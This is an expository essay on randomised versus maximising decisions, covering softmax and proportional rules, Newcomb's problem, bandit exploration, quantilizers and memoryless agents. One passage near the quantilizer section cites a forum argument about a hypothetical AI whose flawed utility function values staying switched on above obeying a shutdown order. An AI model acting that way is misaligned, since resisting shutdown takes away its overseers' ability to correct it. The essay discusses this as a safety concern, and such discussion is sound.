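# Choosing the best action or choosing at random: randomised decisions and agents that predict themselves

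## The two ways of choosing, and the argument against randomising

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, firm, animal or computer program, should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. The standard advice is to take an action whose outcomes are best on average. An agent that always does so is a maximiser. A sampler instead draws its action at random, giving better-looking actions a higher probability but leaving the others some chance.

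Samplers sometimes take an action that they rate below another, which seems wasteful. Even so, game theorists recommend randomising to players who face a clever opponent, statisticians use it to assign patients to treatments, and engineers build it into programs that learn by trial and error. All three practices took their modern form between 1923 and 1935 (Icard, 2019, *Why Be Random?*). All three have also met resistance from Bayesians, who hold that an agent should assign a probability to everything it is unsure of and then maximise expected utility.

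An agent may also be unsure of its own behaviour. It can forecast what it will do, and sometimes the forecast affects which action looks best. Even the maximiser's instruction to take the best action can then become hard to follow or interpret.

### Expected utility and mixed acts

*On the normative status of mixed strategies* (Zollman, 2020) illustrates the standard theory with a traveller who must book either a short itinerary with a tight connection or a long one with a comfortable layover. The two possible bookings are the actions. The first flight will leave either on time or late, and these two possibilities, which are outside the traveller's control, are the states. An action and a state together determine an outcome, such as a quick trip or a missed connection. A number called the utility measures how much the agent, here the traveller, values each outcome.

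Zollman gives the quick trip a utility of 1, the missed connection a utility of 0, and a delay a probability of 0.2. The long trip lies somewhere in between. Say it is worth 0.6 if the short one would have worked, because the traveller will regret the wasted hours, and 0.9 if the short one would have failed. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities it might bring, each weighted by the probability of the state that brings it:

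EU(a) = Σ p(s) × U(a, s), summed over all states s.

The short trip comes to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 and the long trip to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66, so a maximiser books the short trip.

The numbers on a utility scale are partly a matter of convention, like degrees of temperature. Adding the same constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves all preferences unchanged, including those between gambles, so it doesn't affect what a maximiser chooses.

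The traveller could also toss a coin. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972; first published in 1954) describes a reader in a rental library who must choose between two detective stories that both look horrifying. The statistician Abraham Wald had pointed out that the reader has many options besides simply renting one or the other, because the reader can let a coin, a die or a table of random numbers decide, with any probabilities the reader likes. Savage calls such an option a mixed act. Game theorists call it a mixed strategy and call the unmixed options pure.

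The randomising device must be independent of the states. A coin that came up "short trip" exactly when the flight was going to be punctual would give the traveller information about the flight. An ordinary fair coin gives the traveller 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.66 = 0.73.

### The proportional rule and the softmax rule

A sampler needs some rule for turning expected utilities into probabilities. The simplest is the proportional rule, which divides each action's expected utility by the total:

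P(a) = EU(a) / Σ EU(b), summed over all actions b.

Icard describes this way of choosing as an influential idea in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. It is easy to carry out, and it favours the actions that look good while still trying the others. It works only if no utility is negative and at least one is above zero.

Suppose three actions have expected utilities of 6, 3 and 1. The maximiser takes the first and gets 6. The proportional rule chooses them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and gets 0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 on average. That is better than choosing each action with equal probability, which would yield 3.33.

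Adding 10 to every utility leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, but the probabilities become 16/40, 13/40 and 11/40, or 0.4, 0.325 and 0.275. On the original scale, the average drops from 4.6 to 3.65. Adding a large enough constant brings the rule as close as one likes to choosing uniformly at random. Subtracting 1 from the original utilities instead gives 5, 2 and 0, so the agent never takes the worst action and the average, still on the original scale, rises to about 5.14. The rule therefore depends on where the zero of the scale lies, which has no meaning in expected utility theory. Anyone who uses the proportional rule has to supply a zero from outside the theory, for instance by counting money or food pellets, where "none" is a natural starting point.

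The softmax rule avoids this trouble by way of the exponential function:

P(a) = exp(β × EU(a)) / Σ exp(β × EU(b)).

The parameter β controls how strongly the rule favours actions with higher expected utility. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the rule approaches the maximiser. The ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their expected utilities, so adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing, and utilities can be negative. Unlike with the maximiser, the unit of utility matters, because dividing all utilities by 10 leaves preferences unchanged but, at a fixed β, makes the softmax sampler much less discriminating.

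| Utilities as written down | Proportional rule: probabilities | Average on the original scale | Softmax with β = 1: probabilities | Average on the original scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 4.6 | 0.947, 0.047, 0.006 | 5.83 |
| 16, 13, 11 (10 added) | 0.4, 0.325, 0.275 | 3.65 | 0.947, 0.047, 0.006 | 5.83 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 (divided by 10) | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 4.6 | 0.426, 0.316, 0.258 | 3.76 |

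Multiplying β by 10 undoes the change in the last row. This shows that β is a fact about the agent separate from its preferences. It determines how large a difference in utility must be before the agent reliably acts on it. Two agents with identical preferences can have different values of β, and expected utility theory doesn't determine which value is right.

### Why mixing cannot beat the best action

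In none of these cases did a sampler reach 6, and there is a general reason for that. Let a mixed act δ give each action a the probability δ(a). Its expected utility is the sum of p(s) × δ(a) × U(a, s) over all states and all actions. Since the draw is independent of the state, one can add up over the states first, and each action's terms then collapse into its own expected utility:

EU(δ) = Σ δ(a) × EU(a).

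The value of the mixed act is a weighted average of the values of its components and, as Savage put it, "a weighted mean cannot be greater than all its terms". The expected loss from randomising is the sum, over the inferior actions, of each action's probability times its shortfall from the best action. For the proportional rule in the first row of the table, the loss is 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, the difference between the best action's value of 6 and the rule's value of 4.6.

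Icard states the point more generally. Let V be any way of assigning values to mixed acts, and call V convex if a mixture is never worth more than the weighted average of its parts:

V(rδ₁ + (1 − r)δ₂) ≤ rV(δ₁) + (1 − r)V(δ₂), for every r between 0 and 1.

If V is convex, some pure action is at least as good as any mixture. Expected utility is linear, and so convex, because the value of a mixture always equals the weighted average of the values of its actions. Randomising can therefore be strictly better than every pure action only if V is not convex.

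The argument does permit randomising when several actions tie for best. If the probability of a delay were 4/13 instead of 0.2, the traveller's two itineraries would have the same expected utility, and so would tossing any coin, fair or biased, to choose between them. The traveller may then toss a coin but is never required to. Zollman notes that this doesn't even help the traveller break the tie, because the possible coin tosses add infinitely many equally good options to the original two. This fits poorly with ordinary life, where people go out of their way to find a coin and want it to be fair.

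Zollman also connects the argument to the value of information. An agent that chooses a mixed act chooses to be less certain of its own action than it could be. In the classical theory, an agent never pays to avoid free information, and for the same reason it never has a reason to prefer not knowing what it is about to do.

### Who has pressed the argument

Savage first applied the argument against randomising to his own profession, statistics. In *Subjective probability and statistical practice*, Savage (1962) observes that when a statistician assigns fertilisers to plots at random in an agricultural trial, the draw may happen to put the treatments in regular slanting lines across the field that coincide with a gradient in the soil. It would be foolish to run that experiment merely because chance had produced it. But a statistician who is going to inspect the layout and reject bad ones could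 simply pick a good one. Savage says an ideal Bayesian would choose the layout they expected to learn the most from.

Icard credits Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, with perhaps the most forceful statement of the argument for games. They treat an opponent's move like any other unknown. The player assigns a probability to each possible move and maximises expected payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the textbook strategy of playing each move a third of the time yields 0 on average whatever the opponent does. A player who thinks the opponent will play rock with probability 0.36, and each of the others with probability 0.32, expects 0.04 from playing paper. Whenever the player thinks the opponent's three moves are not equally likely, at least one move has a higher expected payoff than the textbook strategy.

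Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, objected that this discards the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. This is a good objection about which probabilities a player should hold, but it doesn't affect the averaging argument. If reasoning about rationality leads the player to consider all three moves equally likely, every reply is worth 0, and mixing is again permitted but not required.

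The physicist E. T. Jaynes went furthest. Jaynes (1995) titled a section of *Probability Theory* "The Folly of Randomization", and held as a general principle that for every randomised method there is a better one without randomness, though it requires more thought. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes the principle with approval in the essay *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*. When a randomised algorithm outperforms a deterministic one, Yudkowsky looks for a stupid mistake in the deterministic one's design. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson disagreed in a debate with Yudkowsky, and *The Power of Noise*, a later essay on the dispute, basically agrees with Aaronson.

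Savage's own position was milder than the argument might suggest. In 1954 he wrote that the importance of randomisation in applied statistics could scarcely be exaggerated. In a footnote to the later edition he said that he would now put it very differently, but he never concluded that randomisation was useless. Kadane and Seidenfeld (1990), in *Randomization in a Bayesian Perspective*, quote his 1961 remark that a naive use of the theory leads quickly to the wrong conclusion that randomisation is worthless for statistics. By 1962 he was looking for an explanation in the people who choose. Their opinions are vague, they are tempted to deceive themselves, and usually more than one of them has a stake in the result. Jaynes makes a similar concession with his phrase about "more thought", since thinking takes time and effort.

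### What the argument assumes

The derivation is short and nobody disputes the arithmetic, but one can dispute whether a given agent, in a given problem, meets the derivation's conditions.

One condition is that the state does not depend on how the agent picked its action. Zollman describes a judgmental acquaintance who offers you a tray with one large cookie and one small one. He will think you greedy if you take the large one and falsely modest if you take the small one, but he will think well of you if he sees you toss a coin. The toss has an effect that neither pure action has, so its value is not an average of theirs. This benefit comes from his belief that you let the coin decide, not from the randomness itself. If you could fool him, you would pretend to obey the coin and take the large cookie. The condition also fails when an opponent learns your strategy before moving, and it is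 questionable when someone can predict your choices but not how your coin will land.

The argument against randomising also assumes that the agent can settle on one probability for each state and work out the consequences. A goalkeeper facing a penalty has only a fraction of a second to do this. Icard draws the modest conclusion from such cases that an agent with no time left to think should take the best-looking option so far, even if it involves randomising. More thought would have turned up something better, but the goalkeeper has no time for it.

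Some theorists decline on principle to use a single probability. Suppose the traveller knows only that the chance of a delay is between 20% and 70%, and ranks options by their lowest expected utility within that range, a rule called Γ-maximin. The lowest expected utility is 0.3 for the short trip and 0.66 for the long trip. But choosing at random, with probability 3/13 for the short trip and 10/13 for the long one, has an expected utility of about 0.69 whatever the chance of a delay, because changes in that chance affect the two trips in opposite directions and the effects cancel out. Γ-maximin therefore ranks the random choice strictly above either trip.

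Zollman regards this as having a serious drawback. Once the coin has landed, the traveller is committed either to the short trip, with a floor of 0.3, or to the long one, with a floor of 0.66, and both are below 0.69. Either result is bad news, so the traveller would rather not look at the coin. That is a strange attitude to have towards one's own travel plans, and it is a reason to doubt the rule before doubting the argument against randomising.

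The argument against randomising also depends on the agent being able to carry out the best deterministic plan. An agent that forgets what it has already done may be unable to do so, and randomising can then achieve results that no fixed action can.

The last condition is easy to miss. In the formula for expected utility, the agent assigns probabilities to states of the world but not to its own actions, which it simply picks.

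### Self-models, and two theories of what an act is worth

A self-model is the set of probabilities an agent has for what it will do, now or later. Having one is different from choosing a mixed act. Zollman gives the example of Julie, who knows that she will order lunch tomorrow but is uncertain what she will order, only because she has not yet thought about it. If she thought about it and decided to let a coin settle the matter, she would still be uncertain, but she would have chosen a mixed act.

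Self-models matter most when the state of the world is linked to what the agent does, for instance because someone has predicted the agent's act. There are two main views of how to evaluate acts in such cases. Causal decision theory judges an act by what it would bring about. If the act cannot influence the state, the agent uses the plain probability of the state, p(s), for every act. Evidential decision theory, which the textbook chapter *Decision Theory* attributes to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, judges an act by how good it would be to learn that one performs it. The agent uses the probability of the state given the act, p(s | a). When acts and states are independent, the two probabilities are equal and the theories agree.

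They lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque. The agent may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both.

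Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and utility is measured in dollars. The evidential theorist values taking one box at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both at 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, and so prefers one box. The causal theorist replies that the million is either already in the box or not. If m is the probability that it is there, taking one box is worth m × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth m × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever m is.

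A causal theorist who knows that the predictor based its decision on what the agent would do must get m from a self-model. An agent that is 90% sure it will take both boxes should put m at 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.108, which makes one box worth $108,000 and both worth $109,000. An agent that is certain it will take only one should put m at 0.99, which makes one box worth $990,000 and both worth $991,000. Changing the self-model can change both values by hundreds of thousands of dollars, but taking both boxes is still worth $1,000 more, so in this problem the causal theorist's choice does not depend on the self-model.

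## Ordering at a restaurant: sampling to learn and to hedge against wrong estimates

The argument against randomising compares the actions open to an agent on a single occasion. But many choices recur, and what the agent learns from one can improve the next. Icard gives the example of a diner who keeps returning to the same restaurant. The diner knows one good dish, but there may be a better one on the menu, and the only way to find out is to order something else. Learning theorists call it exploration when an agent takes actions that look inferior in order to learn what they lead to. On the last visit, the diner has no reason to explore and should order whatever looks best.

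### A diner who plans one meal ahead

Suppose the house dish is worth 6 to the diner every time. The diner thinks a new dish has a 30% chance of being worth 10 and a 70% chance of being worth 2, and one taste will settle which. The new dish's expected utility tonight is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, so a maximiser who plans only one meal ahead orders the house dish. The diner learns nothing about the new dish from that meal, so the calculation is the same on every later visit and the diner never orders it. If the new dish is in fact worth 10, the diner misses out on 4 units of utility each time.

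A diner who tries every dish once can still get stuck with a worse one if the dishes vary from night to night. Suppose dish A pleases the diner on 90% of nights and dish B on 50%, and after one taste of each the diner always orders the dish with the better average so far. There is a 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% chance that A disappoints on its first night while B pleases. The diner then orders B for ever, because A's average is 0 and B's average, which includes one success, always stays above 0.

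Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out when "greedy" learners, maximisers that look only one step ahead, get stuck on a mediocre dish. It depends on whether there is a decoy, which is a mistaken picture of the menu that makes a mediocre dish the best one but is accurate about that dish. A diner who believes the decoy orders the mediocre dish, finds it as good as expected, and so never gets evidence that the picture is wrong. For finite sets of possible pictures, they prove that a greedy learner that starts with one taste of each dish has some chance of getting stuck for ever if a decoy exists, and that otherwise its average loss per visit shrinks to zero. For example, there is no decoy when the diner knows the sum of two dishes' success rates, because eating one then also reveals the other's rate. The chance of getting stuck can be very small,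 but most of the standard problems they examined usually have a decoy.

### Three remedies on a two-dish menu

The simplest remedy is to use one of the sampling rules. With expected utilities of 6 and 4.4, the diner orders the new dish with probability 4.4/10.4, or 42%, under the proportional rule and 17% under the softmax rule with β = 1. Under either rule, the diner eventually tastes the new dish but keeps sampling afterwards. If it turns out to be worth 2, the diner still orders it on 25% of visits under the proportional rule (2/(6 + 2) = 0.25) and on 1.8% under the softmax rule.

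Thompson sampling goes back to a 1933 proposal for dividing patients between two treatments in a clinical trial. On each visit, the diner draws one hypothesis at random according to their beliefs, orders the dish that would be best if that hypothesis were true, and then updates their beliefs on the result. The diner draws "the new dish is worth 10" with probability 0.3 and orders the new dish, or draws "the new dish is worth 2" with probability 0.7 and orders the house dish. The first taste of the new dish leaves only one hypothesis, so the diner orders the better dish on every later visit.

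The Bayes-optimal plan treats the whole series of visits as one decision. A diner with n visits left who tastes the new dish now has an expected value of 4.4 for that meal. On each of the other n − 1 visits, the diner will order whichever dish has proved better, which has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2. Always ordering the house dish is worth 6n in total, so tasting the new dish first is better by 1.2n − 2.8. This is positive only when n is at least 3, so the plan is to order the new dish immediately in that case and never otherwise. No random plan can beat this deterministic one, by the averaging argument applied to whole plans instead of single meals.

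| Rule | Chance of ordering the new dish on the first visit | Expected total, 10 visits | Expected total, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser planning one meal ahead | 0 | 60.0 | 600.0 |
| Proportional rule | 0.42 | 58.8 | 603.3 |
| Softmax rule, β = 1 | 0.17 | 64.3 | 704.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.30 | 66.6 | 714.4 |
| Bayes-optimal plan | 1 | 69.2 | 717.2 |

Over ten visits, the proportional rule does worse than never exploring, because it learns which dish is better but then uses that knowledge poorly. Thompson sampling comes close to the optimal plan on a long stay. It takes an average of 2.33 extra visits to try the new dish, losing 1.2 on each. It does poorly on a short stay. With one visit left, its expected value is 5.52 instead of 6, and it beats the one-meal maximiser only when there are at least four visits.

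The optimal plan was easy to find because one taste removed all the uncertainty. On a menu of twenty dishes that each may or may not please on a given night, each visit has forty possible outcomes, and ten visits have about 10¹⁶. Some of these histories can be merged, but Icard notes that solving such problems exactly is intractable in general. There is a shortcut if the dishes are independent of one another and the diner discounts future meals at a constant rate. The diner can then compute a score called the Gittins index for each dish separately, and ordering the dish with the highest score is optimal.

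### What the rules lose in the long run

Learning theorists measure performance by regret, which is how much less an agent can expect from its rule than from always taking the truly best option. If regret is linear, meaning that it grows in proportion to the number of visits, T, the average loss per visit never shrinks to zero. The greedy diner with dishes A and B loses at least 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 per visit on average, however long the series. The proportional rule and the softmax rule with a fixed β also have linear regret, though in the table's example the softmax rule loses only 0.07 per visit once the diner has tasted the new dish.

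Lai and Robbins (1985) showed that a learner that does well on every problem of this kind must have a regret of at least the order of log T / Δ, where Δ is the gap between the best option and the next. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) shows that the softmax rule can't reach this bound by raising β steadily over time. Even an agent that already knows every option's average must raise β about as fast as log t / Δ, where t is the round number, or it will take the worse option too often.

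Their counterexample has one option that always pays 1/2 and a better one that pays 1 with probability 1/2 + Δ and otherwise 0. Suppose the better option pays nothing on its first trials. Its average is then 0, so the softmax rule picks it with probability of about exp(−β/2). If β rises as c log t with c above 2, these probabilities shrink so fast that their sum over all future rounds is finite, and the agent has a real chance of never trying the better option again. Since Δ is below 1/2 here, the rate needed to stop the waste, log t / Δ, is more than 2 log t and therefore fast enough to cause this lock-in.

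A schedule that keeps β low for a long first stretch works, but setting it requires knowing Δ and T in advance. The underlying problem is that softmax uses only the average of an option's past results and ignores how many results went into that average. When Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues added more noise to the scores of options with fewer trials, regret fell to the order of (log T)² / Δ without requiring knowledge of Δ or T. In practice, the schedule may matter less than the theory suggests. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) keeps β fixed in its experiments because earlier tests had found no practical advantage in changing it.

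Thompson sampling takes into account how many times each option has been tried. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that has tried two options about a thousand times each, with success rates near 0.6 and 0.4, and a third only a handful of times, with an estimated success rate of 0.4. A greedy agent would take the first option indefinitely. An agent that sometimes picks an option uniformly at random would use as many of those random trials on the second option as on the third, even though the second is almost certainly inferior to the first. Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability that it is the best, which here is about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. Experiments first suggested, and several papers then proved, that its regret on such problems grows at the optimal logarithmic rate.

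The agent has to keep a hypothesis long enough to act on it. Russo and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts in the middle of a corridor and doesn't know which end has the reward. If the agent draws a hypothesis and keeps it until it reaches an end, it learns the answer on its first attempt. If it draws a new one at every step, it wanders back and forth, and the expected number of attempts grows exponentially with the length of the corridor.

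An agent can explore well without randomness. "Upper confidence bound" rules add a bonus to each option's estimated value, larger the less the option has been tried, and pick the highest total. They also achieve logarithmic regret. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) instead uses the greedy rule but credits every option with some imaginary past successes. With five imaginary successes in five imaginary trials, a dish that disappoints on its first night has a score of 5/6 instead of 0, and the diner returns to it once the rival's score drops below that. The diner can still settle permanently on the worse dish, so regret is still linear in principle, but the risk shrinks exponentially as the credit grows. In simulations with a limited number of rounds, well-tuned versions matched or beat Thompson sampling because they explored less. The main reasons to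 explore at random are therefore that it is simple and needs little tuning.

### When the estimates themselves are suspect

An agent may also have reason to suspect that its utility estimates contain errors that further trials won't correct. The optimizer's curse is a mild form of this problem. If ten dishes are equally good and the diner's estimate of each contains an independent, normally distributed error, the highest estimate will be too high by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, so the diner should expect to be disappointed. But when all the estimates are equally noisy, the dish with the highest estimate is still the best bet, so the curse alone gives no reason to sample.

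The danger is greater when the errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring actions. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a program that has to make money on the stock market and whose utility function counts only profit. Leaving out everything else hardly matters for ordinary trading plans, but the most profitable plan might crash the market.

For such cases Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. It starts from a trusted distribution γ over actions, such as the plans that human brokers tend to propose, each with its usual frequency. The agent ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and draws from what is left in the original proportions. Scaling the kept part up so that it sums to 1 multiplies each probability by 1/q, so the quantilizer's probability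 Q(a) for any action is at most γ(a)/q. Now let c(a) be the harm from action a that the utility function leaves out, with no action having negative harm. Then

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a).

The expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, whatever the harm is and wherever it lies.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common plans with estimated profits of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000, and the top one crashes the market. A maximiser always picks that plan. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 draws evenly from the best hundred plans, so it picks that plan with probability 1%, ten times the brokers' own rate of 0.1%. Its estimated profit averages 950.5, compared with 1,000 for the maximiser and 500.5 for the brokers. A smaller q brings more profit but a weaker guarantee. The bound also depends on how rare ruinous plans are in the trusted distribution.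 If one in ten of the brokers' plans were ruinous, those plans might fill the whole top tenth, and the same quantilizer would always choose a ruinous one. A task that people almost never accomplish requires a q so small that the bound means little.

By the agent's own estimates, the quantilizer gives up 49.5 units of profit, as the averaging argument implies. A Bayesian might prefer to put a probability on each plan's hidden harm, subtract the expected harm from the profit and maximise, which is better if the agent can do it. If it can't, any fixed choice is risky, because the harm might be in exactly that plan, and the agent would then do 1,000 times the harm of the trusted distribution. Drawing from a hundred plans limits the factor to ten, even if the agent doesn't know which plans are harmful.

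The softmax rule has no such limit. With β = 1, it would choose the market crash with probability 63%, or with near certainty if the estimate for that plan were 1,010 instead of 1,000. A contributor to the online discussion *Which of the standard alignment arguments do you think no longer hold* similarly argues that replacing maximisation with softmax would hardly change the behaviour of an AI whose flawed utility function assigns a far higher value to staying switched on than to obeying an order to shut down.

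### Matching the odds, and deciding from a few samples

People also sample, and sometimes this makes their guesses less accurate. Suppose the left of two lights comes on in 70% of trials and the right one in 30%, in random order, and a person has to guess which will come on next. Someone who always guesses "left" is correct 70% of the time, while someone who guesses "left" on 70% of trials and "right" on 30% is correct only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Psychologists call the second strategy probability matching. It makes some sense for a person who suspects a hidden pattern, since any correct pattern would have to contain 30% "right", but it is a mistake if the order is random.

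Thompson sampling would not produce probability matching. Russo and colleagues warn against confusing a draw from one's beliefs about an option's success rate with a draw of a single outcome. After a few hundred trials, nearly every plausible estimate gives the left light the higher success rate, so a Thompson sampler picks the left light almost every time. A person who imagines one outcome and bets on it is right 58% of the time.

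People may do something like the latter. Brockbank, Holdaway and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling Data, Beliefs, and Actions*, review the theory that people decide by calling a few possibilities to mind instead of weighing them all. If each person relies on one or two mental samples, that would explain why, in many experiments, a group's answers closely follow the correct probabilities while each person's answers vary erratically.

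In experiments, people who estimated what share of the world's airports are in the United States gave more similar answers when asked again immediately than when asked three weeks later. Among those asked again immediately, people with poorer memory gave second answers less similar to their first. People seem to reuse an old sample while they remember it and draw a new one when they don't. How randomly people behave also depends on incentives and setting. Icard reports that people who are told to produce a random sequence make too few long runs, but that in competitive games for money they produce sequences that pass fairly strict tests of randomness.

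Using so few samples can be sensible. In the lights task, a person who copies one recalled trial is right 58% of the time. Following the majority of three recalled trials raises this to 61%, and following the majority of five raises it to 63%. If answering takes ten seconds and each recollection adds one more, a person who recalls one trial gets 3.16 answers right per minute, compared with 2.83 for three recollections and 3.00 for blind guessing. Brockbank and colleagues cite a broader analysis that found one or a few samples to be optimal in many tasks, given reasonable assumptions about the time or effort sampling takes. This reasoning explains one-off decisions better than long series, because a person who has noticed that "left" is more common can say it every time without recalling anything.

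Small samples also miss rare events. An outcome with a 10% chance will be absent from five observations 59% of the time, and people often stop after very few observations even when they could easily make more.

### Softmax as a way of setting priorities

In *We can do better than argmax* (Effective Altruism Forum, October 2022), Gavin recommends sampling to whole communities. ("Argmax" is the mathematical term for picking the option with the highest value.) Gavin argues that people who want to do the most good should not all work on the top-ranked problem, because that leads to crowding, leaves nobody to look for better options, and makes people go through disruptive career changes whenever two closely ranked problems swap places. The post instead recommends spreading effort as the softmax rule does, widely at first and more narrowly as the community learns. Under this approach, some people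 should work on the second or third problem even if everyone agrees on the ranking.

Several commenters replied that a sensible maximiser would spread people across problems anyway. Suppose the first person to work on problem A adds 10 units of good, the second 10/2, the third 10/3 and so on, while for problem B the figures are 6, 6/2, 6/3 and so on. The best use of ten people is to put six on A and four on B, which yields 37.0 units, against 29.3 if all ten work on A. The maximiser can find this split without randomising, by comparing ways of dividing the group rather than comparing problems as a naive maximiser would. The post concedes in an appendix that maximising at this higher level could get all the benefits, but argues that people can't do the calculation well in practice.

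Other objections concern whether softmax spreads effort in the right way. On the copy of *We can do better than argmax* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that softmax scores each option on its own, whereas investors add bonds to their shares because bonds tend to hold their value when shares fall. Another noted that some projects need a critical mass, so splitting a scarce resource between two of them ruins both. On the original post, a commenter doubted that having people work on a problem reveals much about how large or neglected it is, and thought that research into priorities would usually reveal more. The result also depends on the unit of utility and on β, and nothing in the argument fixes either.

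The best technical defence in the comments comes from online learning. Suppose an opponent sets the payoffs of two options each round, giving 0 to the option that a learner following the best past record will choose and 1 to the other. After T rounds the learner has a total of 0, while at least one option has a total of T/2 or more. Softmax applied to past totals, with a suitable β, keeps the expected shortfall from the best single option to the order of √T, as long as the opponent can't foresee the draws. This is a strong guarantee against an adversary, but a charity dealing with diseases or asteroids doesn't face an opponent that sets payoffs to thwart it.

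According to a follow-up comment two weeks after publication, the post should have covered the effort of working out priorities, treated individuals and communities separately, and at least mentioned the Gittins index, which is optimal in cases where softmax is "highly principled suboptimal cope".

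## Stop signs and the absent-minded driver: randomising without memory

With enough computation, the diner could always have found a deterministic plan at least as good as any random one. But an agent also needs memory to carry out a plan, because it has to know which steps it has already taken. Icard argues that an agent with too little memory can gain from randomising even if it knows every relevant probability and has unlimited time to think.

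### Thirty-five stop signs

In Icard's example, a driver will pass 35 stop signs at empty intersections. At each sign there is an independent 10% chance that a patrol officer is watching. A ticket costs 20 units of utility, so skipping a sign costs 2 on average. Stopping wears out the car, and each stop does more damage than the one before, so that K stops cost 1.1^K in total. A driver who stops K times and skips the other signs has an expected cost of

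2 × (35 − K) + 1.1^K.

The 32nd stop adds 1.9 to the wear, but the 33rd would add 2.1, which is more than the penalty of 2 for skipping a sign. The best plan is therefore to stop 32 times and skip three signs, in any order. The total is 6 for the skipped signs plus 21.1 for wear, or 27.1.

To follow this plan, the driver has to remember how many signs they have skipped. Suppose the driver remembers nothing and the signs all look alike. A deterministic driver must then do the same thing at every sign. Always stopping costs 28.1 and never stopping costs 71. A driver who instead skips each sign with probability q, tossing a fresh coin each time, has an expected cost of

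70q + (1.1 − 0.1q)^35.

The second term is the expected wear. Each sign multiplies the wear by 1.1 if the driver stops and by 1 if not, so the average factor per sign is 1.1 − 0.1q. The average factors can be multiplied together because the tosses are independent. Icard's choice of q = 0.1 gives 7 + 20.4 = 27.4, and the best value of q, about 0.08, is only slightly better. Tossing the coin recovers about 70% of what the driver loses by having no memory.

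A single toss at the start of the trip would not help. A driver with a 10% chance of skipping every sign and a 90% chance of stopping at every sign has an expected cost of 0.1 × 71 + 0.9 × 28.1 = 32.4, which is worse than always stopping, as the averaging argument implies. The gain from randomising at each sign also depends on how the wear builds up. If every stop did the same damage, the expected cost would be linear in q, and either always stopping or always skipping would be at least as good as randomising.

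### Guessing a coin with two memory states

A small memory also limits what an agent can learn. Suppose someone repeatedly tosses a coin that lands heads with probability 0.99 or 0.9, each equally likely. After each toss, the agent guesses which coin it is. After 100 tosses, an agent that could count would guess the 0.9 coin if it had seen at least four tails and the 0.99 coin otherwise, and it would be right about 99% of the time.

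Now suppose the agent is a machine with only two memory states, one for each guess. Its next state can depend only on its present state and the latest toss. For a series of up to about 240 tosses, the best deterministic machine of this size starts by guessing the 0.99 coin and switches permanently to the other guess at the first tails. But even the 0.99 coin eventually lands tails, so after 500 tosses the machine almost always guesses the 0.9 coin. In a longer series, a machine that also switches back at the next heads does better, but only slightly, because heads are common with both coins. It is right 54.5% of the time, however long the series.

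Icard reports a better design, based on a general result that Hellman and Cover published in 1970 and 1971. The machine still switches to the 0.9 coin after tails. After heads in that state, it switches back with a probability of about 3.35%, so switching back takes about thirty heads on average. A deterministic machine could arrange this only by counting.

With the 0.99 coin, the machine leaves the right guess with probability 0.01 per toss and returns to it with probability 0.99 × 0.0335 = 0.033. In the long run it spends 0.033 / (0.033 + 0.010), or 77%, of its time on the right guess. With the 0.9 coin, it switches to the right guess with probability 0.1 and leaves it with probability 0.9 × 0.0335 = 0.030, which again gives 77%.

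| Tosses so far | Machine that switches permanently: correct | Randomised machine: correct |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 85.3% | 79.5% |
| 50 | 80.0% | 78.1% |
| 100 | 68.3% | 77.0% |
| 200 | 56.7% | 76.8% |
| 500 | 50.3% | 76.8% |

Hellman and Cover judged machines by their long-run share of correct guesses. Over fewer than about 60 tosses, the machine that switches permanently is the better of the two.

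### Kuhn's theorem and why it fails here

These results seem to conflict with a theorem that the game theorist Harold Kuhn published in 1950. In Icard's version for computing machines, if there are finitely many possible inputs, and memory and time are unlimited, then any randomising machine behaves exactly like a mixture of deterministic ones. This is because we could make all the machine's random draws in advance and write them on a list. Given the list, the machine is deterministic, so by the averaging argument some list makes it at least as good as the random machine.

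The theorem fails when memory is limited, because the deterministic machines in the mixture may need more memory than the random one. To use a list of 500 draws, the two-state guesser would have to keep track of which toss it had reached, which takes a counter with 500 settings and so up to 1,000 states instead of two. Every deterministic two-state machine, and every mixture of them, is close to chance after 500 tosses, while the guesser that makes a fresh draw at each toss is right 77% of the time.

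Icard gives a further example that seems to me to belong elsewhere.

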